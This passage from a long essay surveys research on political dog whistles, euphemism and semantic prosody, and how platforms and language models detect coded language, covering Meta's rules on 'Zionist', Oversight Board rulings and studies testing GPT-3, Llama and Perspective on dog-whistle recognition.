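| General public: likelihood of voting for him | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The coded phrase improved Pentecostals' impression of the candidate by almost half a point and hardly affected anyone else's. The openly religious sentence also pleased Pentecostals, but it put other people off. Henderson and McCready's signalling game predicts this pattern.

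The results for voting are less clear. The coded phrase seems to have slightly reduced the candidate's support among the general public, and the differences among Pentecostals were not quite statistically significant. Those differences became weaker when Albertson included Pentecostals who did not know the phrase, as expected if the hymn was responsible.

### Whether open appeals work just as well

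Albertson's openly religious sentence reduced the candidate's support outside the in-group. Mendelberg's theory predicts that an openly racist message will fare even worse, because most of its intended audience will reject it too. Huber and Lapinski (2006) tested this in *The “Race Card” Revisited* with two experiments on more than 6,300 people, far more than anyone had used before. In the first, participants saw an advertisement against welfare that showed a black woman (the implicit version), the same advertisement with an added complaint about "especially blacks" (the explicit version), or an unrelated advertisement. People tended to reject the explicit version. But the implicit version was no better at bringing out racial resentment than the explicit one, and neither differed significantly from the unrelated advertisement.

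Mendelberg replied that many participants had probably never seen their assigned advertisement. In an earlier study that used the same web-television system, technical faults had prevented 4,614 of 7,464 people from seeing one. If the same proportion missed it here, about 62%, the measured effect would be only 38% of its true size. Huber and Lapinski had also asked about racial attitudes immediately before showing the advertisements. Those questions could have made everyone think about race, including people who then saw the unrelated advertisement. Mendelberg also cited 17 studies, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which racial cues did affect opinion.

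*Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication* (Huber and Lapinski, 2008) rejected these criticisms and argued that the studies supporting Mendelberg also had serious flaws. Neither side has a decisive case. The 62% comes from a different study, so nobody knows how many people missed the advertisements in this one. But ten of Mendelberg's 17 studies had fewer than 300 participants, and researchers are less likely to publish a small study that finds no effect. Most of the 17 also compare a coded message with a non-racial one, so they are good evidence that coded messages can work but don't show that open ones work less well.

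*The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, 2018) reports four experiments with nationally representative samples. Racial attitudes strongly influenced people's opinions whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many participants recognised the hostility in the messages but were not angry or disturbed. If this reaction is typical, exposing a coded appeal will often tell people something they already know and do not mind.

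Valentino and colleagues think norms have changed. *Trumping the Equality Norm* (Anspach 2021), a study of reactions to Donald Trump's tweets, also concludes that the norm of racial equality has weakened in the Trump era. But Trump may not be the cause. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) reports experiments from before his rise and after his election, and Mendelberg's distinction between coded and open appeals did not hold for anti-black appeals in either period. Either the norm was already weakening, or the difference was never as large as her experiments suggested.

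#### Which voters respond

The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer asked which white Americans respond to such messages. According to Brown University (2019), they measured racial resentment in more than 800 people about two weeks before the experiment. This timing avoids one of the problems Mendelberg saw in Huber and Lapinski's design. Each participant then read a passage by Ronald Reagan about welfare and inner cities, an openly racist text about food stamps, or a senator's complaint about global warming "alarmists".

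After reading Reagan's words, liberals with high racial resentment became more negative about welfare. Conservatives did not, but they already supported it less. In a second experiment, on gun control, resentful liberals were again the ones who responded to the coded message, favouring stricter limits on gun ownership.

Wetts writes in Talking Points Memo that the researchers had not predicted this and that others should test it further. She suggests that conservatives may have heard such arguments so often that one more has no effect. She stresses that most liberals have little racial resentment and were not swayed. The openly racist text also swayed the same resentful liberals, even though participants overwhelmingly agreed that it was offensive. Recognising a message as racist did not cancel its effect, at least for these people.

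It is uncertain whether coded messages still have an effect of their own. *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming* (2021), a review, treats it as an open question whether they still prime white Americans' racial attitudes.

### How opponents and speakers respond

Tokeshi and Mendelberg tested several ways a politician can reply to an attack. The 766 participants, all white, read about the pardon and then read either one of the replies or, for comparison, an unrelated story. The table shows which replies clearly improved the politician's standing against his rival.

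| Reply | White politician, black criminal | Black politician, black criminal | Black politician, white criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the attack racial | Yes | No | No |
| Explains the pardon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks the rival on the economy | Yes | No | No |
| Calls the attack divisive, without mentioning race | No | No | No |
| Does not reply | No | No | No |

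Pointing out the coded appeal helped the white politician but not the black one. The researchers checked whether participants thought a black politician who pointed it out was less competent or more left-wing, and found no sign of either. In a smaller preliminary experiment, pointing it out did not clearly help even the white politician.

Explaining the pardon was more reliable. The politician pointed out that the trial judge had recommended it and that the parole board, which included members chosen by the other party, had agreed unanimously. This reply helped in every pairing in the preliminary experiment. A coded attack also has to be damaging when taken literally, so a politician can answer the literal charge without having to prove that the attack contains a code.

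Another way to expose a coded appeal is to state the speaker's motive. Demos' *Exposing racism works better than silence* describes an experiment in which activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota to test two answers to a candidate's dog whistles about tax cuts and "illegal aliens". One did not mention race. The other said that the candidate was setting people against each other to gain power for himself and kickbacks for his donors. Demos, which campaigns on these issues, reports that the second answer worked better. This may be because it exposed the racial appeal or because voters dislike kickbacks.

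A speaker accused of a racial appeal can also accuse the critic of making one. In 2008 Barack Obama said that his opponents wanted voters to worry that he did not look like the presidents on dollar bills. John McCain's campaign replied that Obama had "played the race card". The exchanges that Tokeshi and Mendelberg tested ended after one attack and one reply, so their results do not show who wins when the speaker accuses the critic in return.

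Asking the speaker to explain a phrase avoids an accusation and lets an innocent speaker clarify what they meant, but none of these experiments tested it. A speaker who intends a second meaning can repeat the literal one. Even if the second meaning becomes clear, the 2018 results suggest that many voters won't mind.

Opponents sometimes adopt the phrase themselves. White's experiment suggests that this is risky. The politicians in his newspaper story wanted to help "inner city families", yet the phrase still brought racial attitudes into white readers' opinions. Opponents can also imitate more broadly, by signaling that they share the attitudes behind the code. Tokeshi and Mendelberg give the example of Bill Clinton, who in 1992 condemned the musician Sister Souljah's remarks about the Los Angeles riots. They did not test this approach, because politicians use it more to attack than to defend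 themselves.

Speakers accused of making coded appeals usually deny it. In 1988 denial did not stop Bush's fall in the polls, but it did work on the press, which did not generally accept Jackson's view until Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990. *Dog-whistling and democracy* (Tillyris, 2023) argues that the effect of exposure depends on whether voters want to punish the speaker, and on whether the speaker can distract them or convince them he is innocent. This fits the mixed results better than a general rule that exposure works or that it doesn't.

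### When the charge is justified

Sceptics complain that people can call almost any phrase a dog whistle. Quillette collects headlines making this charge about trans issues, covid vaccines and a Labour Party tweet about Rishi Sunak, and observes that most such attacks come from people to the left of the target. Tillyris, who defends some dog whistles, agrees that people use the term as a political weapon and that this is one reason it is vague.

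The sceptics have a point that an accuser can defend a dog-whistle charge in a way that makes it impossible to disprove. The accuser can say that a denial is just what one would expect from someone using a dog whistle, and that listeners who heard nothing were not meant to hear it. To make the charge testable, the accuser has to say which listeners get which message, and what they would think or do differently without it.

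Albertson's experiment meets this standard. If Pentecostals who knew the hymn had rated all three versions of the speech alike, that would have been evidence against the claim about "wonder-working power." White's comparison of "inner city" with "poor" instead tests whether the effect comes from the phrase or the policy, as the surveys on "welfare" and "assistance for the poor" did.

It also helps to include a group that should not respond to the coded appeal. *White by Another Name?* reports four experiments, with 4,307 people, that tested whether politicians can use complaints about anti-Christian bias as a racial dog whistle. After reading about such bias, white Christians perceived more bias against white people, but black Christians did not. White Christians also thought that a politician who raised the subject would be more willing to fight for white people. If both groups had reacted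 the same way, race would have been a poor explanation.

Researchers can also test an explanation by looking for an effect where it predicts none. Bonikowski and Zhang (2023), in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, found that criticism of elites could make people more hostile to minorities. To check whether people who dislike elites also tend to dislike outsiders in general, they used an economic version of the message and measured feelings about countries that compete with the United States for jobs. They found no comparable effect. They conclude that politicians have combined attacks on elites with ethnic nationalism so often that the first now evokes the second.

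All this evidence is about the effect a phrase can have on an audience. Showing that a particular speaker intended that effect would take other evidence, such as Lee Atwater's remarks about replacing slurs with abstract language. Tillyris notes that such admissions are rare. A speaker's behaviour with different audiences can also suggest intent. In 1999, according to an account that Tillyris cites, Tony Blair displayed a book against the monarchy during an interview with *Guardian* journalists, one of whose colleagues had written it. Blair later denied any republican sympathies to the *Daily Mail*, whose readers mostly support the monarchy.

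Many accusations rest on much less evidence. In 2020 Trump planned a rally on Juneteenth, a black holiday, in Tulsa, the scene of one of the worst racist attacks in American history. Informed Comment says the media called this a racist dog whistle, which implies that white nationalists would see the date as a friendly gesture and other people would miss its significance. But journalists noticed the date before the rally. To support the charge, they would need evidence that white nationalists took the date as a message to them. To show that Trump intended it, they would also need to know how he and his staff chose the date.

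## Euphemism, and how a neutral word takes on a colouring

*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) describes euphemisms as milder, more indirect or more abstract expressions that replace direct or emotionally loaded ones and refer to the same events. When a military spokesman reports "collateral damage", for example, everyone at the briefing knows that he is talking about dead or injured civilians. He has no second message to deny, unlike a politician accused of using a dog whistle.

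A euphemism can change how people feel about something even when they all know what the speaker is talking about, so it does not need one audience that understands and another that doesn't.

### Pacification and enhanced interrogation

George Orwell (1946) gave the classic account of political euphemism in *Politics and the English Language*, where he translated several official phrases of his time. "Pacification" meant bombing defenceless villages, driving out the inhabitants and machine-gunning their cattle. "Transfer of population" meant robbing millions of peasants of their farms and sending them off along the roads. Orwell thought governments needed such phrases "to name things without calling up mental pictures of them".

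His examples do not quite fit the definition, because many newspaper readers in 1946 would not have known what a particular "pacification" involved, so the word also hid facts from them. Political euphemisms often soften a fact for people who know it and keep others from learning it.

People can also disagree about whether a phrase is a euphemism. The American government used "enhanced interrogation" for methods that its critics call torture. According to *The enhanced interrogator*, James Mitchell, a psychologist who took part, consistently denied that the methods were torture. In the early years of the War on Terror, the administration argued that torture had to cause pain equivalent to organ failure or death, whereas the Convention Against Torture requires only severe pain or suffering. Someone who accepts the administration's definition can regard "enhanced interrogation" as an accurate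 name for something less than torture, so calling it a euphemism means taking a side on what the interrogators did.

### What milder wording does to people's judgement

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested whether a milder term makes an action seem more acceptable, and whether people then regard the speaker who chose it as dishonest. They ran four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about someone's actions, each with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. In one pair, which Kara-Yakoubian (2021) reproduces in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions*, Emily works at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse".

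In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. In the third, they judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also received factual details of the event.

The agreeable terms made people judge the actions more favourably. Participants nevertheless considered both kinds of statement largely truthful and the speakers considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. This is a weak comparison, because a speaker can be more trustworthy than a liar but still less trustworthy than someone who uses a plain word such as "slaughterhouse".

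Walker and colleagues found that telling people the details of what happened reduced a euphemism's effect but didn't eliminate it. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from what the euphemism leaves out, and some from the wording itself.

*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports a similar result for bribery and fraud, from studies with 3,081 participants in total. People who read a euphemism for the offence thought it less serious and were less inclined to punish the offender. Participants who were prompted to translate the euphemism into plain language only partly corrected their judgements.

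Gorodnicheva and colleagues also found that euphemisms soften judgements. They asked 38 people to read short stories about violations of norms, such as lying and professional misconduct, and to rate the severity of each violation from 0 to 5. Participants gave significantly lower ratings when a story used a euphemism instead of a plain word. Plain words also produced a larger electrical response in the participants' brains between about half a second and a second after the word appeared, which previous studies have linked to reassessing what one has read. An earlier response, linked to noticing that a word does not fit, did not differ reliably. The researchers conclude that readers detect the violation either way but judge it less harshly when a euphemism describes it. This agrees with the idea that a euphemism changes people's attitude to something they already know about, although a study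 of 38 people could easily miss a small difference in the earlier response.

In all these experiments, it is hard to change the word without also changing the facts it describes. One of Gorodnicheva and colleagues' pairs was "to lie" and "to conceal", but a person can conceal something by keeping quiet, which many people consider less bad than lying. Similarly, "meat processing plant" can mean something different from "slaughterhouse", because some meat processing plants do not slaughter animals. Part of the measured effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a description of a milder act.

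Participants in the 2021 studies also knew nothing about the speakers. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) used political phrases instead, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", and compared them with a neutral description of the same event, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". People trusted a speaker who used their own side's phrase more than one who used the neutral description. They considered a speaker who used the other side's phrase untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. So a speaker can lose trust by choosing loaded words, but mainly among opponents, whom the speaker may not be trying to win over.

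### The euphemism treadmill

In *The Game of the Name*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) described what he called the euphemism treadmill. People invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word becomes tainted by what it refers to, and they need another. "Garbage collection" became "sanitation" and then "environmental services". "Toilet" once covered any care of the body, as it still does in "toilet kit". It then replaced "water closet" and later needed replacing itself. Pinker concludes that "concepts, not words, are in charge", so a new name takes on the colouring of the concept and does nothing to improve it.

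Pinker coined the phrase "euphemism treadmill", but Wiktionary's entry for it traces the observation back to Sharon Henderson Taylor, who wrote about a "euphemism cycle" in 1974. Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, finds the process common in words for race and ethnicity, disease and disability.

Lists of words that became pejorative are weak evidence for a general law, because their compilers leave out the words that didn't. *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* provides a more direct test. Participants viewed people more negatively when they were described as having special needs than when they were described as having a disability or a particular condition. A polite term can therefore fail, but the euphemism treadmill doesn't quite predict this result. If the concept determines the colouring, "special needs" should become as negative as "disability",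 but not more negative. The difference may arise because the two terms call different people to mind.

There is also evidence that the process can stop or reverse. Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* (2026) points out that words can improve as well as worsen, which linguists call amelioration. In one of Pinker's own examples, "ghetto" replaced "slum", "inner city" replaced "ghetto", and then, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, "slum" came back. (The same example suggests that a euphemism can later become a racial code word.) "Pass away" has been a polite way to say "die" for centuries, although attitudes to death have hardly improved in that time.

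An experiment on swearing counts against the claim that words have no power of their own. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011) had people read aloud swear words, euphemisms for them and neutral words while electrodes on the skin measured their emotional arousal. The swear words produced a stronger response than the euphemisms, although both express similar ideas. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce suggest that people learn to associate the sound of a swear word directly with a feeling. Pinker could reply that the euphemism treadmill takes decades and that these euphemisms have not yet taken on the same emotional charge, but the choice of word still matters in the meantime.

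The linguist John McWhorter, in a passage in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, considers the treadmill inevitable and even healthy, because people can change their words faster than their opinions. Pinker likewise says that names for minorities will stop changing once there is equality and mutual respect. On this view, a new name takes on a negative connotation only while the old attitude lasts. That is plausible, but it can make the theory impossible to disprove, because the theory's defenders can say that the attitude persisted if the word becomes negative and that it improved if the word doesn't. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the attitude separately from the word.

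It is also unclear how an attitude gets into a new word. Schaden, in *Changes In expressive meaning*, notes that, with one exception, nobody has given a precise mechanism for the euphemism treadmill, and proposes to study it with a computer simulation. One possible mechanism is that a new word gradually picks up the colouring of the words around it. If people complain about "sanitation" in the same terms they once used for "garbage collection", someone who never heard the old name can still learn to find the new one distasteful.

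### Semantic prosody

Linguists have found this kind of colouring in words that nobody introduced as euphemisms. In the 1980s John Sinclair was studying corpora, large computer-searchable collections of real text, and noticed that "set in" is usually said of bad things, such as rot, decay, malaise and despair. In 1993 Bill Louw developed the idea of semantic prosody, the good or bad colouring that a word takes from the words it usually appears with.

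This colouring can differ from the meaning of the sentence. "He lacks skill" is a criticism, but "lack" has a positive prosody because people usually talk about lacking good things such as skills, power or knowledge.

The verb "cause" is the best-studied example. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) compares people's ratings of words with the words that most often follow them in a large corpus of American English.

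| | "Cause" | "Restore" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the word by itself (1 = unpleasant, 9 = pleasant) | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Ten most common words that follow it | death, problems, damage, pain, cancer, trouble, concern, disease, effect, harm | order, confidence, balance, power, health, faith, sense, democracy, government, peace |

Nine of the ten words after "cause" are unpleasant, and the tenth, "effect", is neutral. Yet people who see "cause" on its own rate it almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

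To measure the difference, Hauser and Schwarz took the 100 most common neighbours of a word, looking up to four places to its right. They first had to exclude words like "the", which follow "cause" often only because they follow everything often. For this they used the mutual information score, which corpus linguists calculate as

log₂(observed count / count expected by chance).

They kept neighbours that scored above 3, meaning the pair occurs more than eight times as often as chance would predict. They then averaged the neighbours' pleasantness ratings, giving more weight to more frequent neighbours.

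Some invented figures show the calculation. Suppose that "cause" is followed 40 times by "problems" (rated 3), 30 times by "damage" (2.5), 20 times by "pain" (2) and 10 times by "effect" (5.5). The average is

(40 × 3 + 30 × 2.5 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 5.5) / 100 = 2.9,

more than two points below the rating of "cause" itself. In the real data, four verbs with a negative prosody had neighbours with an average rating of 3.90, and four with a positive prosody had neighbours with an average of 6.10.

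#### Whether the colouring affects judgement

A pattern in a corpus might have no effect on readers. A word has a semantic prosody when it takes on a positive or negative colouring from the words it usually appears with. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic Prosody*, review experiments in which they replaced such a word with a synonym that lacks its prosody. In one, participants read that a substance "causes" or "produces" endocrination of abdominal tissue, and judged whether endocrination is good or bad. The researchers had made up the word "endocrination", so participants had little besides the verb to judge by.

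| Wording | Participants | Judgement | With the first word | With the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substance "causes" or "produces" endocrination | 405 | Endocrination is bad | 72.9% | 48.5% |
| A politician's law "caused" or "produced" additional work for families | 601 | How much families like the law, from 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Daniel came back "utterly" or "totally" changed | 651 | Impression of Daniel, where 0 is average | −0.10 | 0.11 |
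| A bank says "we lend" or "we loan" more than money | 607 | Liking for the slogan, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 2.99 |

With "produces", people divided almost evenly, as one would expect for a word that means nothing. With "causes", nearly three-quarters thought endocrination was bad.

The effect on the politician's law is very large, but prosody probably doesn't explain all of it. "Additional work" suggests chores after "caused" and jobs after "produced", so the two groups may have been judging different laws. The results for Daniel and the bank, where the facts stay the same, are probably a better guide to how prosody affects an ordinary sentence.

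The words that usually surround a term can also affect people's judgments in ways that its apparent mildness would not predict. Hauser and Schwarz cite research in which participants were less likely to find a person guilty of "rape" or "sexual assault" than of "nonconsensual sexual intercourse". The original researchers suggest that the terms differ in how strongly their usual contexts associate them with guilt. People may also want more proof before convicting someone of a crime with a harsher name.

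#### Association or inference

Readers of the endocrination sentence may have reasoned that its writer would be unlikely to use "causes" for something good. Alternatively, "causes" may have brought bad things to mind without any reasoning. To separate these explanations, Hauser and Schwarz used a task with no writer to reason about.

Seventy-eight students briefly saw a verb, then sorted a noun as positive or negative as fast as they could. People usually sort negative words faster after an openly unpleasant word such as "hate". The students also sorted negative nouns faster after "cause" and other verbs that tend to appear near negative words, and positive nouns faster after verbs that tend to appear near positive words, such as "restore". Verbs with similar ratings but no such neighbours, such as "reply" and "describe", had neither effect. A second experiment, with pictures in place of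 nouns, gave the same result.

The negative group included the verb "ease", which often appears beside "pain" even though easing pain is good. If "ease" behaved like the rest of its group, the students' reactions reflected which words often occur together rather than what the sentences containing them mean.

The priming experiments used only eight verbs with a prosody, and some may be less neutral than their ratings suggest. "Commit" could get a middling rating because people commit crimes and also commit themselves to a marriage. The researchers also did not control what the students had previously read, so they could not show directly that the neighbouring words created the association. Other experiments that Hauser and Schwarz cite come closer to showing this. In these, people came to like neutral words more after repeatedly seeing them paired with positive words, even when the pairs appeared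 too briefly to notice.

It is also uncertain how common such words are. In a rough search of 13,772 words, Hauser and Schwarz found 307, or about 2%, with clearly pleasant or unpleasant neighbours whose ratings clearly differed from the word's own. Most words with unpleasant neighbours, such as "kill", are unpleasant themselves.

People learn these patterns from what they read and hear, so different groups may learn different ones. Scientists often write "cause" without implying anything bad, but Hauser and Schwarz suggest that a doctor who says a pill "causes" some change might unintentionally worry a patient. The same phrase can therefore affect two audiences differently without anyone planning a code.

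### Three routes to a connotation

Suppose that someone looking for a flat comes to dislike the word "cosy" in property advertisements. There are three ways this might have happened.

A friend may have told her that "cosy" means small. This takes only one sentence to say, and she can repeat it to anyone who asks, as people can with the coded meaning of the number 88. If the friend later admits it was a joke, she can drop the belief.

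She may instead have inferred it by wondering why the estate agent wrote "cosy" instead of giving the floor area. This inference depends on what she believes about the agent. If she finds out that the agency's software puts "cosy" in every advertisement, she can no longer infer anything about the flat from the word. Henderson and McCready's account of dog whistles relies on this sort of inference, and the partisans in Walker's experiments probably rely on it too when they distrust a speaker for using the other side's phrase.

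Or she may have read hundreds of advertisements in which "cosy" appeared beside a tiny floor area, until the word itself made her feel cramped. She could learn the association this way without any explanation or theory about the agent, and this route is the most similar to a language model's training. She may not even know she has the association. If a researcher asked her to rate "cosy", she might call it pleasant, much as people call "cause" neutral. Finding out about the software would probably not help her much, because the association never depended on the agent's reasons.

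A researcher can look for the first route by asking her what the word means, and for the second by changing what she knows about the agent. The third needs a test like the one with the verbs, which measures her reaction without asking for her opinion. The routes can also combine. A newspaper reader may have heard someone explain what politicians mean by "welfare", drawn conclusions about the people who use the word, and spent years seeing it beside stories of fraud. Correcting the explanation would leave the other two influences in place.

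## How moderators look for coded language

In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley said it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* lists "cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle for "Jewish", but many listeners would have taken Hawley to be complaining about worldly, well-travelled people. A social media moderator who sees the word has to decide about one post, under a rule that also has to work for everyone else who uses it, and she can't run an experiment to see how the word affects readers.

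Many coded words are hard to moderate because their innocent meanings are often the more common ones. Antisemites use "cosmopolitan," "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as code to attack Jews, but other people use the same words to write about cocktails, city life and interest rates. Banning the words would remove too many ordinary posts, and allowing them everywhere would leave the antisemitic ones up.

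### Why most flagged posts can be innocent

An invented example shows how much the rarity of coded uses matters. Suppose that 1,000,000 posts contain a certain word and that 2% of them, or 20,000, use it as code. A detector catches 90% of the coded posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags

- 20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000 coded posts, and
- 980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000 ordinary ones.

Only about 27% of the 67,000 flagged posts are coded. Researchers call this share the detector's precision. Its recall, the share of coded posts that it catches, is 90%. If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, nearly three-quarters of the deleted posts would contain no coded language, and 2,000 coded posts would still be online.

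Catching more of the coded posts would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 20,000 but made the same number of false alarms would have a precision of 29%. Cutting the original detector's false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise its precision to 79%. Knowing where a post comes from also helps. On a forum where 30% of the uses are coded, 89% of the posts flagged by the original detector would be coded.

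### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

Meta had to make this choice about the word "Zionist". The word often refers to supporters of a political movement, and Meta lets people attack political movements. But some people use it to mean "Jew" or "Israeli", and Meta does not allow attacks on people for their religion or nationality.

For years Meta treated the word as a substitute in only two situations: when a post compared Zionists to rats, and when the context made the meaning plain, as in a post that mentions Jews celebrating Passover and then says "I hate those Zionists". Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) extended the rule in July of that year, after the company had consulted 145 academics, campaigners and other outsiders. Meta said it would also remove posts that

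- claim that Zionists run the world or control the media;
- compare them to pigs, filth or vermin;
- call for physical harm to them;
- deny their existence; or
- mock them for having a disease.

Posts that are explicitly about the political movement could stay. Moderators therefore look at what a post claims about Zionists and do not have to decide what "Zionist" means in general. Secret control of the media is an old accusation against Jews, so a post that makes it against "Zionists" is more likely than most to be using the word as a substitute. Coded uses are probably much more common than 2% among the posts that the rule covers, but the rule misses coded posts that avoid these themes.

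Some groups thought the rule would still apply to too many posts. 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights organisation, warned in a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace and others that it would probably add to the confusion of a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. This objection is strongest for denials of existence, since someone who writes that there should be no Zionists may only want the movement to end. It is weaker for comparisons to vermin, which are degrading whatever the word means. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how often "Zionist" stood for "Jew" or "Israeli" in each kind of post, so outsiders cannot work out how many ordinary posts the rule would remove.

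#### Signals a reviewer can check

Meta left open how to treat statements such as "Zionists are war criminals". It sent three related cases to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions. One post called Russians and Americans criminals, another said that "all Israelis are criminals", and a third said that "all Indians are rapists".

In *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), the Oversight Board restored the post about Russians and Americans because its author was probably criticising two governments. A majority agreed with Meta that the other posts attacked whole peoples. The Board recommended that moderators look for objective signals. A mention of soldiers, police or officials suggests that the target is a state, as does an accusation of the sort of crime states commit, such as an atrocity. The word "all" suggests that the target is a people. Reviewers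 can check these signals without guessing the author's motives, though the Board acknowledged that linguistic signals vary between languages.

Meta had also considered letting its specialists decide such cases, since they can take more context into account than ordinary reviewers. But it pointed out that this would rarely happen and might seem unfair to users whose posts never reached a specialist. Reviewers therefore have to decide most cases from the post itself.

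The Board took a similar approach to the pro-Palestinian slogan "From the river to the sea". It ruled that the slogan alone is not a call to violence, but that hateful language beside it may justify removal (Axios, *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation*, 2024). In later cases about symbols used by both hate groups and innocent users, such as the Kolovrat (a Slavic wheel design), the Board asked Meta to build a system to detect sudden spikes in wrongful removals. Such a spike could mean that a symbol has become popular with people unconnected to the hate group.

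#### The 2025 rewrite

Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025. According to Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, the new version allows significantly more. The current policy, Meta's *Hateful conduct*, still lets moderators treat certain words as substitutes for a protected group, but it does not name "Zionist". It bans claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions. It no longer lists denials of existence or comparisons to filth, which were both in the 2024 announcement.

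Meta also began to rely more on users to report posts and less on finding them itself, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta denies that its changes led to more antisemitic posts. User reports are a poor way to find coded language. Only people who understand the code and object to it, often because it is about them, have a reason to report it.

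### What users do when a platform blocks a word

A TikTok search for "pornstar" returns no results. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post whose author wrote the term with three emojis instead. The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network, and had two trained annotators mark every disguised expression. The annotators found 1,737, in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers had deliberately included many posts that seemed likely to contain code, so this percentage can't be taken as the rate for all posts.

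Some disguises are harder to moderate than others. "Coc@!ne" has no innocent use, so a platform that knows about it can block it as easily as "cocaine". A substitute that sounds like the blocked word is harder to moderate if it is already an ordinary word. Firoozfar and colleagues found substitutes based on sound in 331 posts and altered spellings in 151. In another 128, people had given an existing word, phrase or symbol a new meaning, as with a dog whistle.

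In a campaign called Operation Google, white supremacists on the forum 4chan deliberately replaced slurs with ordinary words, including "Google". A platform can ban a slur with little disruption to other users, but it can't ban "Google". Blocking a slur may therefore push users toward code words that are harder to moderate.

The evidence that bans cause such changes is less direct. Firoozfar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users replaced code words once they became recognisable, which fits the life cycle of a dog whistle. But the posts they studied all come from a period of about eight months, so they show which disguises people use, not what changed after a particular ban.

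People also disguise words for good reasons. Firoozfar and colleagues note that members of marginalised groups do it to discuss sensitive subjects that a platform would otherwise hide. Detecting a disguised word therefore does not show that anything is wrong with the post.

### Recognising a known code

Software that looks for dog whistles may need to recognize that "cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish", determine whether a particular post uses it that way, or find a code that nobody has listed yet. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and a system that is good at one may be nearly useless at another.

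*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* reports the first large test of whether a language model can identify the coded meanings of dog whistles. The researchers compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles from academic papers, news reports and wikis, and asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what each one meant, using 12 versions of the question. GPT-3 gave the coded meaning 8.5% of the time without a definition of dog whistles or a hint that the meaning was secret, and 54.3% of the time with both. At least one version of the question worked for 80.3% of the dog whistles, so the model had often learned the coded meaning but did not produce it without a hint.

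GPT-3 answered correctly 56.0% of the time for codes from mainstream politics and 29.4% for internet slang. One explanation is that journalists have written about the political codes. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned the codes from seeing people use them or from articles that explained them.

Moderators who know what a code means can still miss posts that use it if their filter does not detect it. The same researchers took 237 templates for hateful sentences and filled in the name of the target group with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective, a widely used Google filter that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. On average, it rated the sentences with dog whistles as much less toxic than those with ordinary names. This supports comparing a filter to a listener who does not know the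 code, although a person would still have noticed the hostility in the rest of the sentence.

Perspective also rated sentences with slurs as less toxic, on average, than those with ordinary group names, and some antisemitic slurs scored particularly low. The researchers suggest that the filter did not recognise these slurs as names for groups of people. It may have given the dog whistles low scores for the same reason, rather than because their meaning is secret.

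#### What the community's own posts add

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3, scored 80.0% at telling the Incels forum's own vocabulary from other words, and 64.4% at the same task for Stormfront. Fuller instructions, which named the forum and described its ideology, had raised its scores by about ten points.

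Examples helped most when models had to explain what a word meant. When models were given ten forum posts that used the word, 90.3% of the definitions for Incels were correct, compared with 44.7% without context. But when models had to decide whether a word belonged to the forum's vocabulary, examples led them to accept more of the right words and also more of the wrong ones.

A word's history also matters for this task, because a code is much easier to look up once someone has explained it in public. The speaker's identity matters less, because the aim is to establish what the word can mean rather than what one person meant by it.

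### Deciding which sense is meant

A moderator who knows that "cosmopolitan" can be a coded insult still has to tell when it is one and when it means the cocktail. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) first tested how well people and models can do this without being told which word to look at. They used 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Sixty-two online workers and four models had to say whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, which word it was and what it meant. The workers picked their answers from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the workers and two of the models.

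| | Online workers | GPT-4, without examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Which word is it? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 73.5 |

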